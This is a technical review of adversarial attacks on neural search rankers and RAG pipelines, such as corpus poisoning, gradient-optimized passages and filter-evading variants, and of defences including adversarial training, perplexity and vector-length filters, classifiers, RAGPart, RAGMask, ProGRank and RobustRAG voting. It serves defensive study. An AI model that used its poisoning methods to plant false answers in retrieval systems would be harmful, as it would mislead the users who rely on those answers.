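Evidence on whether larger models resist attacks better is mixed. Li and colleagues found that bigger Qwen3 retrievers tended to be more robust. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) compared three reward models, which score chatbot answers much as rerankers score passages. The 3-billion-parameter model generally resisted attacks better than the 1-billion and 8-billion models, and adding an unrelated sentence to an answer raised its score more often in the larger models.

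### Training on one attack and facing another

The same paper has the broadest test of whether protection carries over between attacks. Tamber and colleagues trained copies of a retriever and a reranker on different kinds of alteration, then attacked every copy in five ways. For most alterations, they added this penalty to the ordinary loss:

w · max(0, s(altered) − s(original))²

Here s is the model's score and w is the weight of the penalty, which applies only when the altered passage outscores the original.

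The table shows the results for the reranker, a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The first two columns give the average number of edits an attacker needs to make an irrelevant passage rank first, with failures counted as 512. An added sentence succeeds if it raises a relevant passage's score, and an added query succeeds if it puts an irrelevant passage first. Quality is the average nDCG@10 across several search tests, multiplied by 100.

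| Trained on | Edits, gradient-guided swaps | Edits, typos and word shuffling | Success, added sentence | Success, added query | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No alterations | 62 | 122 | 21.1% | 3.08% | 61.5 |
| Typos and word shuffling | 106 | 270 | 23.0% | 3.05% | 62.1 |
| Gradient-guided swaps | 178 | 202 | 21.8% | 2.96% | 61.5 |
| Small shifts in word vectors | 76 | 168 | 20.1% | 3.29% | 62.2 |
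| Added sentences and queries | 52 | 112 | 0.2% | 0.03% | 61.9 |
| All four | 151 | 273 | 0.3% | 0.03% | 62.4 |

Protection carried over between different ways of editing words, but hardly at all between word edits and insertions. Training on swaps nearly tripled the number of swaps an attacker needed, but left the reranker just as easy to fool with an added sentence. Training on insertions almost eliminated insertion attacks but made the reranker slightly easier to attack with swaps. Only training on both helped against every type of attack.

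None of these methods reduced quality, so the trade-off isn't inevitable. Quality may have held up partly because Tamber and colleagues chose the strength of the training based on how well the rankers did on ordinary held-out data.

The retriever was harder to protect. Gradient-guided swaps succeeded every time, and combined training raised the number of swaps needed only from 16 to 24. However, it cut the success rate of added sentences from 31.2% to 10.4%.

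Word edits also still worked against the reranker most of the time. After the reranker was trained on gradient-guided swaps, 88.3% of such attacks eventually put an irrelevant passage first. But an attacker who makes over 100 edits to a typical MS MARCO passage has probably rewritten most of it, so little of the original message would survive. The number of edits is therefore a better guide to robustness than the success rate. Tamber and colleagues also show that a defence looks stronger when the attacker has less computing time, which is a reason for caution about PIAT's results against attacks limited to 20 swaps.

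The *RobustMask* paper has a smaller cross-attack test, on BERT rerankers and the TREC 2019 queries. The table shows how often an attack moved a passage into the top ten. (The paper labels these figures "defense success rate", but its discussion treats them as the attacker's success.)

| | Query words pasted in | Song and colleagues' collisions | PAT | PRADA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 92.9% | 51.2% | 29.3% | 78.6% |
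| Trained on shifts in word vectors | 73.8% | 75.6% | 31.7% | 38.1% |
| Trained on PAT's triggers | 57.1% | 43.9% | 26.8% | 31.0% |
| RobustMask, 60% of words hidden | 33.3% | 22.0% | 14.6% | 33.3% |

Training on PAT's triggers more than halved PRADA's success rate but barely affected PAT's own, which fell from 29.3% to 26.8%. The percentages are consistent with samples of 41 or 42 attacks, in which case PAT's drop is one fewer successful attack. Training on shifted vectors seems to have made the collisions more effective, and that change is larger and harder to attribute to chance.

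Hiding words did best overall, probably because it doesn't depend on examples of a particular attack. However, the test favoured this method because the attacks changed at most 5% of the text, and each inserted trigger pushed an equal amount of text off the end of the passage.

Neither cross-attack test included commands aimed at an LLM reranker or sentences optimized to connect a passage with the query, as in IDEM and CRAFT. The insertions that almost never succeeded after training were random sentences and copied queries, which are easier to recognize. An operator who rents a model through an API usually can't retrain it in these ways and has to look for adversarial documents instead.

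## Detecting and containing adversarial passages

An operator can defend against adversarial passages at three points without changing the ranker. A filter can remove suspicious passages during indexing, and a check at retrieval can keep them out of the results. The operator can also change how the language model uses retrieved passages, to limit the damage from any adversarial ones that get through.

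### Perplexity and vector length

The simplest filters compute one number for each passage, usually its perplexity, and discard passages above a threshold.

Chen, He and colleagues (2023), who also developed IDEM, built a benchmark for such filters in *Defense of Adversarial Ranking Attack in Text Retrieval*. They took MS MARCO passages that MiniLM had ranked below 50th, altered them with PRADA, PAT or IDEM, and kept those that rose in the ranking. This gave about 164,000 adversarial passages, each paired with its original. The table shows how well two filters performed when the researchers set the thresholds using only the passages altered with PRADA.

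| | Originals flagged | PRADA caught | PAT caught | IDEM caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Term-spam detector | under 1% | 0.8% | 1.6% | 3.9% |
| Perplexity | 16–18% | 69.8% | 31.5% | 17.2% |

The perplexity filter caught most of PRADA's passages but flagged IDEM's about as often as the originals. A classifier for ungrammatical text caught more of PRADA's passages (83.2%), but it also flagged 21% of the originals.

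Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues (2025), in *RAGPart & RAGMask*, found a similar pattern in attacks on dense retrievers. Documents from Natural Questions had a perplexity of 143 before any attack. Gradient-based changes aimed at ANCE raised this to 5,726, but pasting in the query lowered it to 119, and using a language model to reword the documents to match the query, an attack the researchers call AdvRAGgen, lowered it to 74. A filter for improbable text would therefore remove unaltered documents before it removed those changed by either of the last two attacks.

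Vector length is another possible warning sign, because attacks on dot-product retrievers often produce unusually long vectors. An operator can discard any passage whose vector is longer than a set limit, though this doesn't help with retrievers that use cosine similarity.

Ben-Tov and Sharif tested both filters against GASLITE, setting each threshold at the highest value found among genuine passages so that the filters would remove none of them. Both filters stopped the basic attack, but not variants optimized to evade them. The variants designed for the perplexity filter kept most of their success on E5. The length filter was harder to evade. On Contriever-MS, the adapted passages reached the top ten for 9.6% of queries, compared with nearly all queries for the basic attack without a filter. The length filter therefore seems worth having on a dot-product retriever, even though an attacker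 can partly evade it.

### Trained classifiers

A classifier can learn signs of manipulation that a single number does not capture. Chen and colleagues trained BERT and RoBERTa to separate the altered passages in their benchmark from the originals. The classifiers did very well when their training data included all three attacks, but poorly on attacks left out of it. Operators can train only on known attacks, so a classifier may offer little protection against new ones.

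Giving the classifier the query as well as the passage made it more accurate, but also more likely to discard passages that really answered the query. Attackers alter passages to look relevant, so the classifier partly learned to treat relevance as a sign of attack. Chen and colleagues therefore advise against using the query.

Tamber and Lin trained two classifiers to detect their own insertion attacks, using ModernBERT, a newer relative of BERT. Both classifiers' training data had the same kinds of examples of inserted queries and keywords, and differed only in the sentences inserted into relevant passages, which were random MS MARCO sentences for one and toxic ToxiGen sentences for the other. The table shows how often each classifier flagged benign passages and missed inserted random sentences.

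| | False alarms, trained on random sentences | False alarms, trained on toxic sentences | Missed, trained on random sentences | Missed, trained on toxic sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MS MARCO, 2019 queries | 1.2% | 0.7% | 0.8% | 26.3% |
| SciFact (scientific claims) | 1.0% | 1.5% | 0.8% | 12.2% |
| TREC-COVID (medical papers) | 1.4% | 1.2% | 8.9% | 23.7% |
| FiQA (finance posts) | 3.2% | 12.6% | 0.8% | 12.9% |

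The false alarm rate was under 2% on every collection except FiQA, where the classifier trained on toxic sentences flagged 12.6% of honest passages. FiQA consists of informal user posts, and Tamber and Lin suspect that the classifier misclassified coarse language as inserted abuse. If so, the filter would wrongly block honest posts by writers who use coarse language far more often than those by other writers.

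The classifier trained on toxic sentences missed only 0.5% of them on the 2019 queries. But it missed about 10% of inserted queries on Climate-FEVER and 12% on SciFact, while the other classifier missed at most 0.5%. Both had been trained on inserted queries, so changing one part of the training data apparently made the classifier worse at detecting them.

In their stricter prompt for GPT-4o as a judge, Tamber and Lin also instructed the model to give a score of 0 to passages with harmful, irrelevant content. On the 2019 queries, the prompt cut the share of passages with inserted toxic sentences that received a perfect score from 24.0% to 0.9%. However, running such a model on every passage in a large collection would be expensive.

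### False alarms in a large collection

Most collections contain far more honest passages than adversarial ones, so even a filter with a 1% false-alarm rate can flag mostly honest passages. Suppose an attacker adds ten passages to MS MARCO's 8.8 million, and a filter catches all ten but also flags 1% of the honest passages, or about 88,000. At one minute per passage, a single reviewer would need about 37 working weeks to check everything flagged. If the operator deletes all the flagged passages instead, the collection loses about 8,800 honest passages for each adversarial one removed.

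The false-alarm rate would have to be about one in 900,000 for even half of the flagged passages to be adversarial. None of the classifiers above has a rate near that low. The perplexity filter in Chen and colleagues' benchmark has a false-alarm rate of about 17%, so it would flag some 1.5 million benign passages.

Benchmark accuracy can hide this problem. In the main test by Chen and colleagues, half of the passages were adversarial, so a filter with a 1% false alarm rate would look nearly perfect. They also ran a more realistic test, in which each list of BM25's first 1,000 results contained at most three adversarial passages. A filter removed passages from each list, and they measured the quality of the final ranking.

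An operator can reduce the harm from false alarms by filtering only the passages the system is about to use. If a RAG system retrieves five passages per question, a filter with a 1% false-alarm rate removes a legitimate one for about one question in 20, and another passage can often take its place. Adversarial passages also make up a much larger share of the results for a targeted question than of the whole collection, so a passage flagged at this stage is more likely to be adversarial.

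### Embedding fragments and masking words

Pathmanathan and colleagues' two defences work at retrieval and don't require a decision about which passages to delete. RAGPart relies on the fact that part of a document usually has a similar embedding to the whole. In its main version, it has four steps:

1. Split every document into five fragments and embed each one.
2. Average the vectors of every possible group of three fragments. Five fragments form ten such groups, so each document gets ten vectors instead of one.
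3. Search ten separate indexes, one for each group.
4. Return the documents that appear in the most result lists.

If an attacker puts a trigger in one fragment, six of the ten groups contain it, so a vote among the lists would not help if the trigger controlled all six. Averaging the fragments' vectors weakens the trigger, because its fragment supplies only a third of each group's vector. When Pathmanathan and colleagues instead joined the fragments' text before embedding it, AdvRAGgen succeeded on 77% of FiQA queries with Contriever, compared with 11% when they averaged the vectors.

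RAGMask checks only the top candidates for a query. It hides a few tokens of a document at a time and recomputes the document's similarity to the query. If the similarity falls by more than a set tolerance, RAGMask removes those tokens, then reranks the documents by the remaining text. The idea is that a trigger accounts for much of an adversarial document's score. But hiding the words that make an ordinary document relevant also lowers its score, so the method can remove useful text.

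The next table shows the results on Natural Questions. Attack success is the share of queries for which the retriever returned at least one document altered by AdvRAGgen. Search success is the share for which it returned at least one relevant document with no attack.

| | Attack success, no defence | RAGPart | RAGMask | Search success, no defence | RAGPart | RAGMask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
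| Contriever | 91% | 6% | 8% | 78% | 54% | 69% |
| ANCE | 79% | 3% | 8% | 55% | 18% | 35% |
| Multilingual E5 | 81% | 7% | 4% | 94% | 76% | 80% |
| GTE Large | 70% | 5% | 7% | 69% | 49% | 59% |

RAGPart and RAGMask blocked most of the attacks, but they reduced search quality by much more than the "minimal drop" that Pathmanathan and colleagues describe. RAGPart lowered search success by 18 to 37 percentage points and RAGMask by 9 to 20. This loss would affect every user, although attackers probably target only a small share of searches.

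Raising RAGMask's tolerance does less harm to search but lets more attacks succeed. On FiQA, a tolerance of 0.01 cut attack success from 95% to 7% and search success from 74% to 66%. At 0.05, search success was almost unchanged at 73%, but the attack succeeded on 28% of queries. At 0.5, RAGMask should leave nearly every document intact, yet attack success was still only 57%, so masking may not explain the whole improvement.

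The gradient-based attacks in the main test were weak, with a success rate of 18% on Multilingual E5. Pathmanathan and colleagues also ran a smaller test with 100 rounds of optimization instead of 30. This raised the success rate to 90% without a defence, but it stayed at 2% or less with either defence. However, they did not optimize any attack against the defences. They argue that such an attack would need unusually long vectors, which an operator could detect. GASLITE's adapted variants are a reason to test that argument directly.

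RAGPart's main drawback is that its index has ten times as many vectors to store and search. Embedding the fragments takes about as much computation as embedding the whole documents once. RAGMask doesn't need a larger index, but it has to run the encoder many times for each query. Checking 20 candidates of 200 tokens each, ten tokens at a time, would take 400 runs.

Neither method can detect a false statement that the retriever would return without any trigger. Pathmanathan and colleagues give the example of a document that places Mount Everest in Spain. It is about as close to a question about Everest's location as a correct document is, and the retriever cannot check the claim. This is a serious gap for RAG, since Contriever returned many of PoisonedRAG's false statements even without the question prepended to them.

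### Penalizing unstable scores

Yin, Qi and Cheng (2026), in *ProGRank*, test a passage's score without changing the passage that the language model receives. (They are not the team that tested hidden commands in LLM rerankers.) They assume that an optimized passage often owes its score to a few fragile features, so small disturbances should make the score behave erratically. For each passage, the method has three steps:

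1. Score the passage 20 times, each time hiding random tokens and switching off random parts of the encoder.
2. For each run, compute the gradient of the score with respect to a small set of the retriever's weights.
3. Lower the passage's original score if the gradients disagree, then rerank the passages.

One measure of agreement is

consistency = ‖average gradient‖ ÷ √(average of ‖gradient‖²)

If all the gradients are identical, the consistency is 1. For two gradients of equal length, it is 0.71 if they are at right angles and 0 if they point in opposite directions. The penalty is −log(consistency), which is 0 in the first case, 0.35 in the second and very large in the third. Another penalty depends on the runs that differ most from the average.

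Yin and colleagues compared ProGRank with three other defences in the same RAG setup. GRADA reranks passages using a graph, GMTP uses masked-token probabilities to detect poisoned passages, and RAGuard leaves out one passage at a time to check its effect. The table gives averages over three attacks, including PoisonedRAG. An attack counted as successful if an LLM judge decided that the response supported the attacker's answer.

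| | Attack success, HotpotQA | Attack success, Natural Questions | Attack success, MS MARCO | Correct answers under attack, Natural Questions | Seconds per query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 91.2% | 75.6% | 89.1% | 16.5% | – |
| GRADA | 8.1% | 5.5% | 2.7% | 56.7% | 0.9 |
| GMTP | 2.1% | 9.3% | 6.9% | 28.0% | 14.6 |
| RAGuard | 37.7% | 30.7% | 38.5% | 40.6% | 118.2 |
| ProGRank | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 38.2% | 4.7 |

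ProGRank blocked the most attacks, but GRADA blocked nearly as many in much less time and led to more correct answers on Natural Questions. Blocking the attacker's answer doesn't guarantee a correct one, because a defence may also remove useful passages or leave the model without an answer.

ProGRank had mixed effects on ordinary questions. On HotpotQA, the overlap between the system's answers and the correct ones fell from 0.440 to 0.304 on a scale from 0 to 1, but on Natural Questions, the share of exactly correct answers rose from 17.5% to 22.5%.

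The zeros in the table should be treated with caution. The paper reports that, by a text-matching measure, attacks against ProGRank succeeded 3.2% of the time on average in one test, with a standard deviation of 31.6 percentage points. That is impossible for a yes-or-no outcome, whose standard deviation can be at most about 18 points when the average is 3.2%. Several of ProGRank's other standard deviations are consistent with samples of ten questions, while many of those for the rival defences are consistent with samples of 100.

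The test was also fairly easy in two respects. Each question came with only 50 genuine passages, so the results don't show how the method would work on a large collection. All three attacks used strings optimized with gradients, the kind of text ProGRank is designed to penalize. Fluent false passages could have more stable scores. Yin and colleagues did test attacks adapted to evade ProGRank, and these succeeded on 1.6% to 3.4% of questions.

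They also cite the 2025 benchmark of attacks and defences by Zhang, Xin and colleagues as evidence that poisoning attacks can adapt to many defences and weaken them. If a fixed set of attacks rarely succeeds against one of the four methods in the table, that is therefore weak evidence that the method works.

### Voting across separate answers

If a poisoned passage reaches the language model, the system can stop it from affecting how the model uses the other passages. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (2024) presents RobustRAG, which divides the retrieved passages into groups, asks the model to answer from each group separately, and combines the answers. In the simplest case, each group is a single passage.

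Suppose a system retrieves five passages for the question "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?" and returns the most common answer among them. An attacker wants that answer to be "Tim Cook".

| Retrieved passages | Votes for the correct answer | Votes for "Tim Cook" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 honest, 1 poisoned | 4 | 1 | Correct |
| 3 honest, 2 poisoned | 3 | 2 | Correct |
| 3 honest, 2 poisoned, but one honest passage lacks the answer | 2 | 2 | Tie |
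| 2 honest, 3 poisoned | 2 | 3 | Attack succeeds |

Each poisoned passage can change only one vote, however persuasive it is. If an attacker replaces *k* passages, the correct answer loses at most *k* votes and the false one gains at most *k*, so the correct answer is guaranteed to win if its original lead was more than 2*k*. If the original vote was five to none, the correct answer still wins after two replacements but can lose after three.

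The vote fails once poisoned passages outnumber the legitimate ones that contain the answer. In PoisonedRAG's attack on Natural Questions, nearly all the retrieved passages were poisoned, so most votes would go to the attacker's answer. Retrieving more passages helps only if the collection has enough good sources on the question.

Real answers are also harder to count than the ones in this example. A model asked to name the highest mountain might answer "Mount Everest", "Sagarmatha" or "Everest is the highest", which should all count as the same vote. RobustRAG handles this with two methods for combining free text.

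Pathmanathan and colleagues argue that RobustRAG's assumptions rarely hold in practice. The retriever must find several relevant passages, each enough on its own to answer the question. That is a problem for HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one passage. The system must also run the language model once for every group, which multiplies the computation needed for each answer.

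Larger groups reduce the number of runs and let the model combine facts, but they give each poisoned passage more influence. If ten passages all support the correct answer and the model processes each one separately, the vote can withstand the replacement of four passages with poisoned ones. If the model processes them in five pairs, three poisoned passages in different pairs could change the result.

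## Whether neural ranking is easier to game than word matching or links

Neural ranking is easier to game than word matching or links in some respects and harder in others. The methods differ mainly in how far an edit can raise a document's rank, how much effort or money it takes, how many queries it works for and how easy it is to notice.

| | BM25 | Dense retriever | Links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on the gain | 2.2 times the weight of each query word | 1 with cosine similarity, no fixed limit with the dot product | No fixed limit |
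| What the attacker needs | The words of the query | The model's weights or embeddings, for optimized text | Other pages that link to the target |
| Queries served | Those whose words the page contains | Many, including some that share no words with the page | All queries that the page already matches |
| Signs of an attack | Repeated words | Often garbled text | Unusual patterns of links |

### What repetition is worth under BM25

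BM25 gives a document d the following score for a query q:

score(q, d) = Σ w(t) · f(t) · (k₁ + 1) ÷ [f(t) + k₁ · (1 − b + b · L/A)]

The sum runs over the words t in the query. The weight w(t) is higher for rare words, f(t) is the number of times the word appears in the document, L is the document's length and A is the average length in the collection. The constant k₁, commonly 1.2, controls how quickly the gain from repeating a word shrinks, and b, commonly 0.75, controls the penalty for length.

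For a document of average length, each word's contribution simplifies to w · 2.2f ÷ (f + 1.2), where w is the word's weight and f is the number of times it appears. One use of a word scores 1.00 times its weight, three uses score 1.57 times and ten score 1.96 times. Repetition can never raise the score above 2.2 times the weight.

The first use of a query word adds the most to a page's score, so an attacker gains more by covering every query word than by repeating one. If a query has two words of equal weight, a page that uses one of them ten times scores 1.96 times that weight, while a page that uses each of them once scores 2.00 times that weight. Repetition still helps. A page that uses each word ten times scores 25% more than one that uses each word three times. A shorter page also helps. A page a tenth of the average length that uses a word three times scores 1.95 times the word's weight,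 almost as much as a page of average length that uses it ten times.

An attacker can do all this without technical skill or access to the search engine, but the page must contain the query's own words.

The length penalty makes it hard to cover many queries with one text. Suppose a spammer packs the words of 100 two-word queries into a 200-word passage, in a collection where the average passage has 58 words. Each word then scores only 0.50 times its weight. A passage of average length that uses both words of a query once would score twice as much for that query.

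### Why a limit on the score does not protect a retriever

Cosine similarity and BM25 both have a maximum score, while the dot product has none. A maximum protects a ranker only if genuine documents already score close to it, and GASLITE's passages outscored genuine documents even under cosine similarity. BM25 also leaves room for manipulated pages to score higher, since a normal page rarely repeats every query word ten times.

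The more important difference is that one optimized passage can be close to many queries in embedding space without containing their words, whereas BM25 cannot match a passage to a query when they share no words. Such an attack takes more work to prepare because the passages rarely transfer between models, as Li and colleagues confirmed. But an attacker only has to do this work once for all the systems that use the same public model.

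### What links add to the cost

Links are harder to manipulate than text because they are on other pages. PageRank, the link measure on which Google originally built its search engine, gives a page p the score

PR(p) = (1 − d) ÷ N + d · Σ PR(q) ÷ (number of links on q)

The sum covers all pages q that link to p, N is the number of pages on the web, and d is usually 0.85. A page with no incoming links scores 0.15 ÷ N, which is treated here as one unit. If a spammer creates 100 such pages that link only to the target, each passes on 0.85 units, and the target's score rises from 1 to 86 units. One link from an established page with 1,000 units and 50 outgoing links passes on 17 units, as much as 20 of the spammer's pages.

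To game link-based ranking, an attacker can build a link farm or pay the owner of an established page for a link. Both take more effort or money than editing a sentence, and a farm works only if the search engine indexes its pages and counts their links. The search engine's operator can also look for groups of pages that exist mainly to link to each other, although a reader of the target page sees nothing unusual.

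A high link score helps a page rank for every query it already matches, but it can't make a page about mortgages relevant to a search for vaccines. Links offer little protection to many RAG systems, because a company's internal documents may contain few of them.

### Contests between people who wanted to rank first

The most realistic direct comparisons use texts that people wrote to rank well. *Ranking Robustness Under Adversarial Document Manipulations* (Goren, Kurland and colleagues, 2018) used data from a contest among 52 students. For each of 31 queries, five or six students wrote texts of up to 150 words and revised them over eight rounds. Between rounds, they saw the ranking and their rivals' texts but did not know how the ranker worked. High positions earned them bonus points towards their course grade.

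Goren and colleagues ranked these texts again with two older learned rankers, RankSVM and LambdaMART. Both use hand-designed features, such as word counts and BM25-style scores. RankSVM adds them up with fixed weights, while LambdaMART combines many decision trees. The top document changed between rounds 59.9% of the time under LambdaMART and 40.1% under RankSVM. RankSVM's rankings were also slightly more accurate, but the difference was not statistically significant.

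Part of the explanation is mathematical. A linear ranker scores a document's list of features x as w · x + b, where w is a list of weights and b is a constant. If an edit changes the features by v, then

change in score ≤ ‖w‖ · ‖v‖

Smaller weights therefore limit the effect of an edit. Developers can keep weights small through regularization, which penalizes large weights during training. Goren and colleagues found that stronger regularization made RankSVM more stable, and that LambdaMART became more stable with fewer and smaller trees. They conjecture that any ranker is more stable if it depends less on the particular examples in its training data.

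That conjecture suggests that large neural networks might be unstable, but Goren and colleagues did not test any. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Are Neural Ranking Models Robust?*, did so with the same student texts and 11 rankers. The following order runs from the ranker whose top result changed least to the one whose top result changed most:

1. BM25
2. Query likelihood, another formula based on word counts
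3. DRMM (neural)
4. RankSVM
5. ColBERT (neural)
6. Conv-KNRM (neural)
7. BERT and Duet, tied (both neural)
8. DSSM (neural)
9. Prank, another linear ranker with learned weights
10. LambdaMART

The two word-matching formulas were the most stable, which supports the view that neural ranking is easier to manipulate. But BERT was more stable than LambdaMART, so replacing an older learned ranker with a neural one would not necessarily make a search engine less stable.

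The test probably favoured BM25, because the students had revised their texts in response to rankings from a version of LambdaMART. The test therefore resembles a transfer attack on every ranker except LambdaMART. If the students had seen BM25's rankings, they might have learned to exploit BM25 instead.

Stability is also an imperfect measure of resistance to manipulation, because a good ranker should move a text up when a student improves it. Human judges considered 87% of the texts relevant, so many of the changes at the top probably replaced one relevant text with another.

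In a separate test, Wu and colleagues added typos to MS MARCO queries. Changing one character lowered DSSM's mean reciprocal rank by only 0.8%, compared with 23.3% for BM25. However, DSSM's original score was less than half of BM25's, and BM25 was still well ahead after the typos. Stability can be misleading because a ranker can be very stable even if it hardly distinguishes between documents.

### Ranking first for several queries

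A later contest gives some support to the opposite view. In *Competitive Retrieval* (Nachimovsky and Raiber, 2024), 84 students competed to rank highly for three wordings of the same question at once. The contest covered 30 topics over ten rounds, with five competitors per topic, some of them bots based on GPT-3.5. It used two rankers: BERT alone, and LambdaMART with nine features, including BM25 and BERT scores.

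The next table groups texts by how many wordings they ranked first for, leaving out those that never ranked first. The last column shows the values expected if the ranker picked one of the five competitors at random each time.

| Wordings won | LambdaMART, AI tools allowed | LambdaMART, no AI tools | BERT, AI tools allowed | BERT, no AI tools | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 17.9% | 17.7% | 62.9% | 65.7% | 79% |
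| Two | 17.0% | 15.2% | 28.5% | 27.6% | 20% |
| All three | 65.1% | 67.0% | 8.6% | 6.7% | 2% |

Winning for a whole topic was much harder under BERT, so a spammer who edits pages by hand would get less from each page. But the result also shows a weakness in BERT, because its rankings for different wordings of the same question had surprisingly little in common. When a text won for one or two wordings, its average position for the others was between 3.2 and 3.5. Placing it at random between second and fifth would give an average of 3.5.

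GASLITE's success with whole topics doesn't contradict this result, because the attack used a dense retriever's gradients. The students saw only the rankings and wrote ordinary text for a cross-encoder. The contest did not test BM25 by itself, so it can't show whether word matching would have been easier to exploit.

The students' attempts to rank well were mostly hard to spot. Most annotators considered only 9% of the texts written without AI tools, and 6% of those written with them, to be keyword-stuffed. These figures may be low because the organizers had warned the students about keyword stuffing. The quality ratings were similar for the two rankers.

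Some instability comes from the competition itself. Nachimovsky and Raiber model a text as a list of shares that describe how much attention it gives to each query. A ranker gives its highest score at a certain share p, and treats anything above that as stuffing. Suppose p is 0.5 and two authors compete for three queries:

1. Author A starts with (0.3, 0.4, 0).
2. Author B answers with (0.4, 0.5, 0.1) and wins all three queries.
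3. A changes to (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and wins the first and third.
4. B changes to (0, 0.4, 0.3) and wins the second and third.

B's last text is A's first one with two queries swapped, so the same sequence can start again with the roles reversed. There is a stable outcome, in which both authors write (0.5, 0.5, 0), but authors who keep making the best reply may never reach it. If p is above 0.5, there is no stable outcome. This model describes simple word-matching rankers better than it describes BERT, so frequent changes at the top of the ranking are not by themselves evidence of a weakness in neural networks.

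### Testing one attack on several kinds of search

Most studies that apply the same edit to different rankers find BM25 harder to game. For example, the words that Parry and colleagues inserted and the passages that Zhong and colleagues optimized were both less effective against BM25 than against some neural models.

These attacks suit neural models, however, so a fair comparison would also include the attack that suits BM25, repeating the query. In Wu and colleagues' earlier tests of PRADA, repeating query words raised almost every passage in BERT's ranking, so neural rerankers have not removed this weakness.

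None of these comparisons includes SPLADE, a learned-sparse retriever. SPLADE uses a neural network to assign each document weights for many words, including related words the document doesn't contain, and stores the weights in an index like BM25's. An attacker could probably raise a query word's weight without writing the word. But queries about different subjects would still match on different words, so it might be harder to make one passage rank highly for all of them than with an ordinary dense retriever.

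Hybrid search combines BM25 with a dense retriever. *Semantic Chameleon* (2026) studies a common version, which rescales both scores to between 0 and 1 for each query and adds them:

combined score = α · vector score + (1 − α) · BM25 score

If hybrid search weights the vector and BM25 scores equally (α = 0.5), an optimized passage with the highest vector score (1) and the lowest BM25 score (0) gets 0.5 overall. A genuine document with scores of 0.8 and 0.7 gets 0.75 and ranks higher. But if the attacker also adds the query's words, the passage could score close to 1 on both. Hybrid search should therefore work best against passages meant for many queries, which can't contain all the necessary words, and offer less protection when the attacker knows the query.

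*Semantic Chameleon* includes an attack optimized against both parts of the hybrid, because an attack designed only for the vector part would make the hybrid look safer than it is. The paper uses only 25 of these joint attacks, so a measured success rate of 50% would have a margin of error of about 20 percentage points. Its larger Wikipedia test uses 2,000 documents, far fewer than most of the corpus-poisoning experiments.

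### Documents that are similar but wrong

Dense retrievers can also have trouble with misleading documents that nobody optimized. *BM25 Wins at Scale* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used 500 questions to compare search methods on a fictional company's files. The files included 326 "traps", documents about the right subject that gave the wrong version, date or decision. A trap might be an old policy document that looks like the current one.

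The researchers kept the questions, correct documents and traps fixed while they added other files. The table shows answer quality, from 0 to 100, when the same language model received the first five chunks from each search method.

| Documents in the collection | BM25 | Dense retriever |
|---|---|---|
| 1,144 | 74.7 | 58.1 |
| 21,614 | 64.9 | 44.2 |
| 511,959 | 50.5 | 29.9 |

Wang and colleagues argue that matching exact words helps BM25 avoid the traps, because company questions often contain precise names and terms. This is plausible, but they did not run the test without traps, so the gap could mean that BM25 is better at finding these documents. On a sample of 90 questions, a direct search with the dense retriever found only 57 of 431 known misleading documents in its top ten. It also found many other misleading documents, so the original set did not cover all those likely to mislead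 it.

BM25's advantage partly depends on how people word their questions. In a test with 1,144 documents and a sample of about 150 questions, BM25 scored around 82 with the original wording and 64 after rewording. The dense retriever scored 52 on the reworded questions. The experiment used one fairly small embedding model, Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, so a stronger one might do better.

The results also don't measure how well BM25 resists attack. Someone who wanted to promote an outdated policy could copy the question's exact words into it, which would raise its BM25 score.

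### Which method is easier to game

BM25 is probably the easiest ranker to game for a single query that the attacker knows. The attacker only has to put the query's words in a document, which a repetition filter or a reranker then has to catch. Replacing BM25 with a neural model makes this attack less reliable in some cases but doesn't prevent it.

A dense retriever is easier to game than BM25 for someone who wants one passage to appear for many different searches. BM25 hinders that attack because it depends on exact words, and the failure of Zhong and colleagues' optimized texts against it supports this. Neural rankers also give attackers more ways to hide an edit, since a synonym or a fluent sentence can change the score without repeating any words.

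The strongest reason to doubt that neural ranking is easier to game overall is that these broader attacks are hard to carry out. Many need the right model, and they often succeed less when the operator changes it or adds a reranker. But the attacks get easier as more systems use the same public models. The evidence doesn't show how links compare, because the student contests used plain text and none of the attack comparisons measured the cost of buying or building links.

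### Search engines in use

Large web search engines can combine these methods. Google announced in 2019 that it had begun to use BERT in web search. At the US government's 2023 antitrust trial against the company, Google vice-president Pandu Nayak testified that neural models such as RankBrain and DeepRank work alongside other signals. One such signal is Navboost, which uses records of what people clicked on in earlier searches.

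An edit that raises a page's neural score can't directly change its click history or incoming links. A new page with neither may therefore gain less on Google than in an experiment where the model sets the whole ranking. How much less is unclear, because Google does not publish the weight of each signal. Attackers can also fake clicks and links, so combining signals makes an attack harder but not impossible.

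Many RAG systems have less protection than Google. Open WebUI's default setup, for example, relied on one public embedding model. Laboratory results for a single retriever apply better to systems like this than to Google.

Researchers created the altered pages used in the attacks on Bing Copilot and Perplexity described earlier. None of the studies discussed here documents a spammer using gradients or a surrogate ranker to promote a page on a public search engine.

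Such pages could exist without anyone recognizing them, because a fluent sentence that an attacker chose with a surrogate looks much like ordinary search optimization. Spammers may also have little reason to use these methods if simpler ones still work. The students in both contests tended to copy features of the texts that had ranked first, which requires no knowledge of the ranking model.
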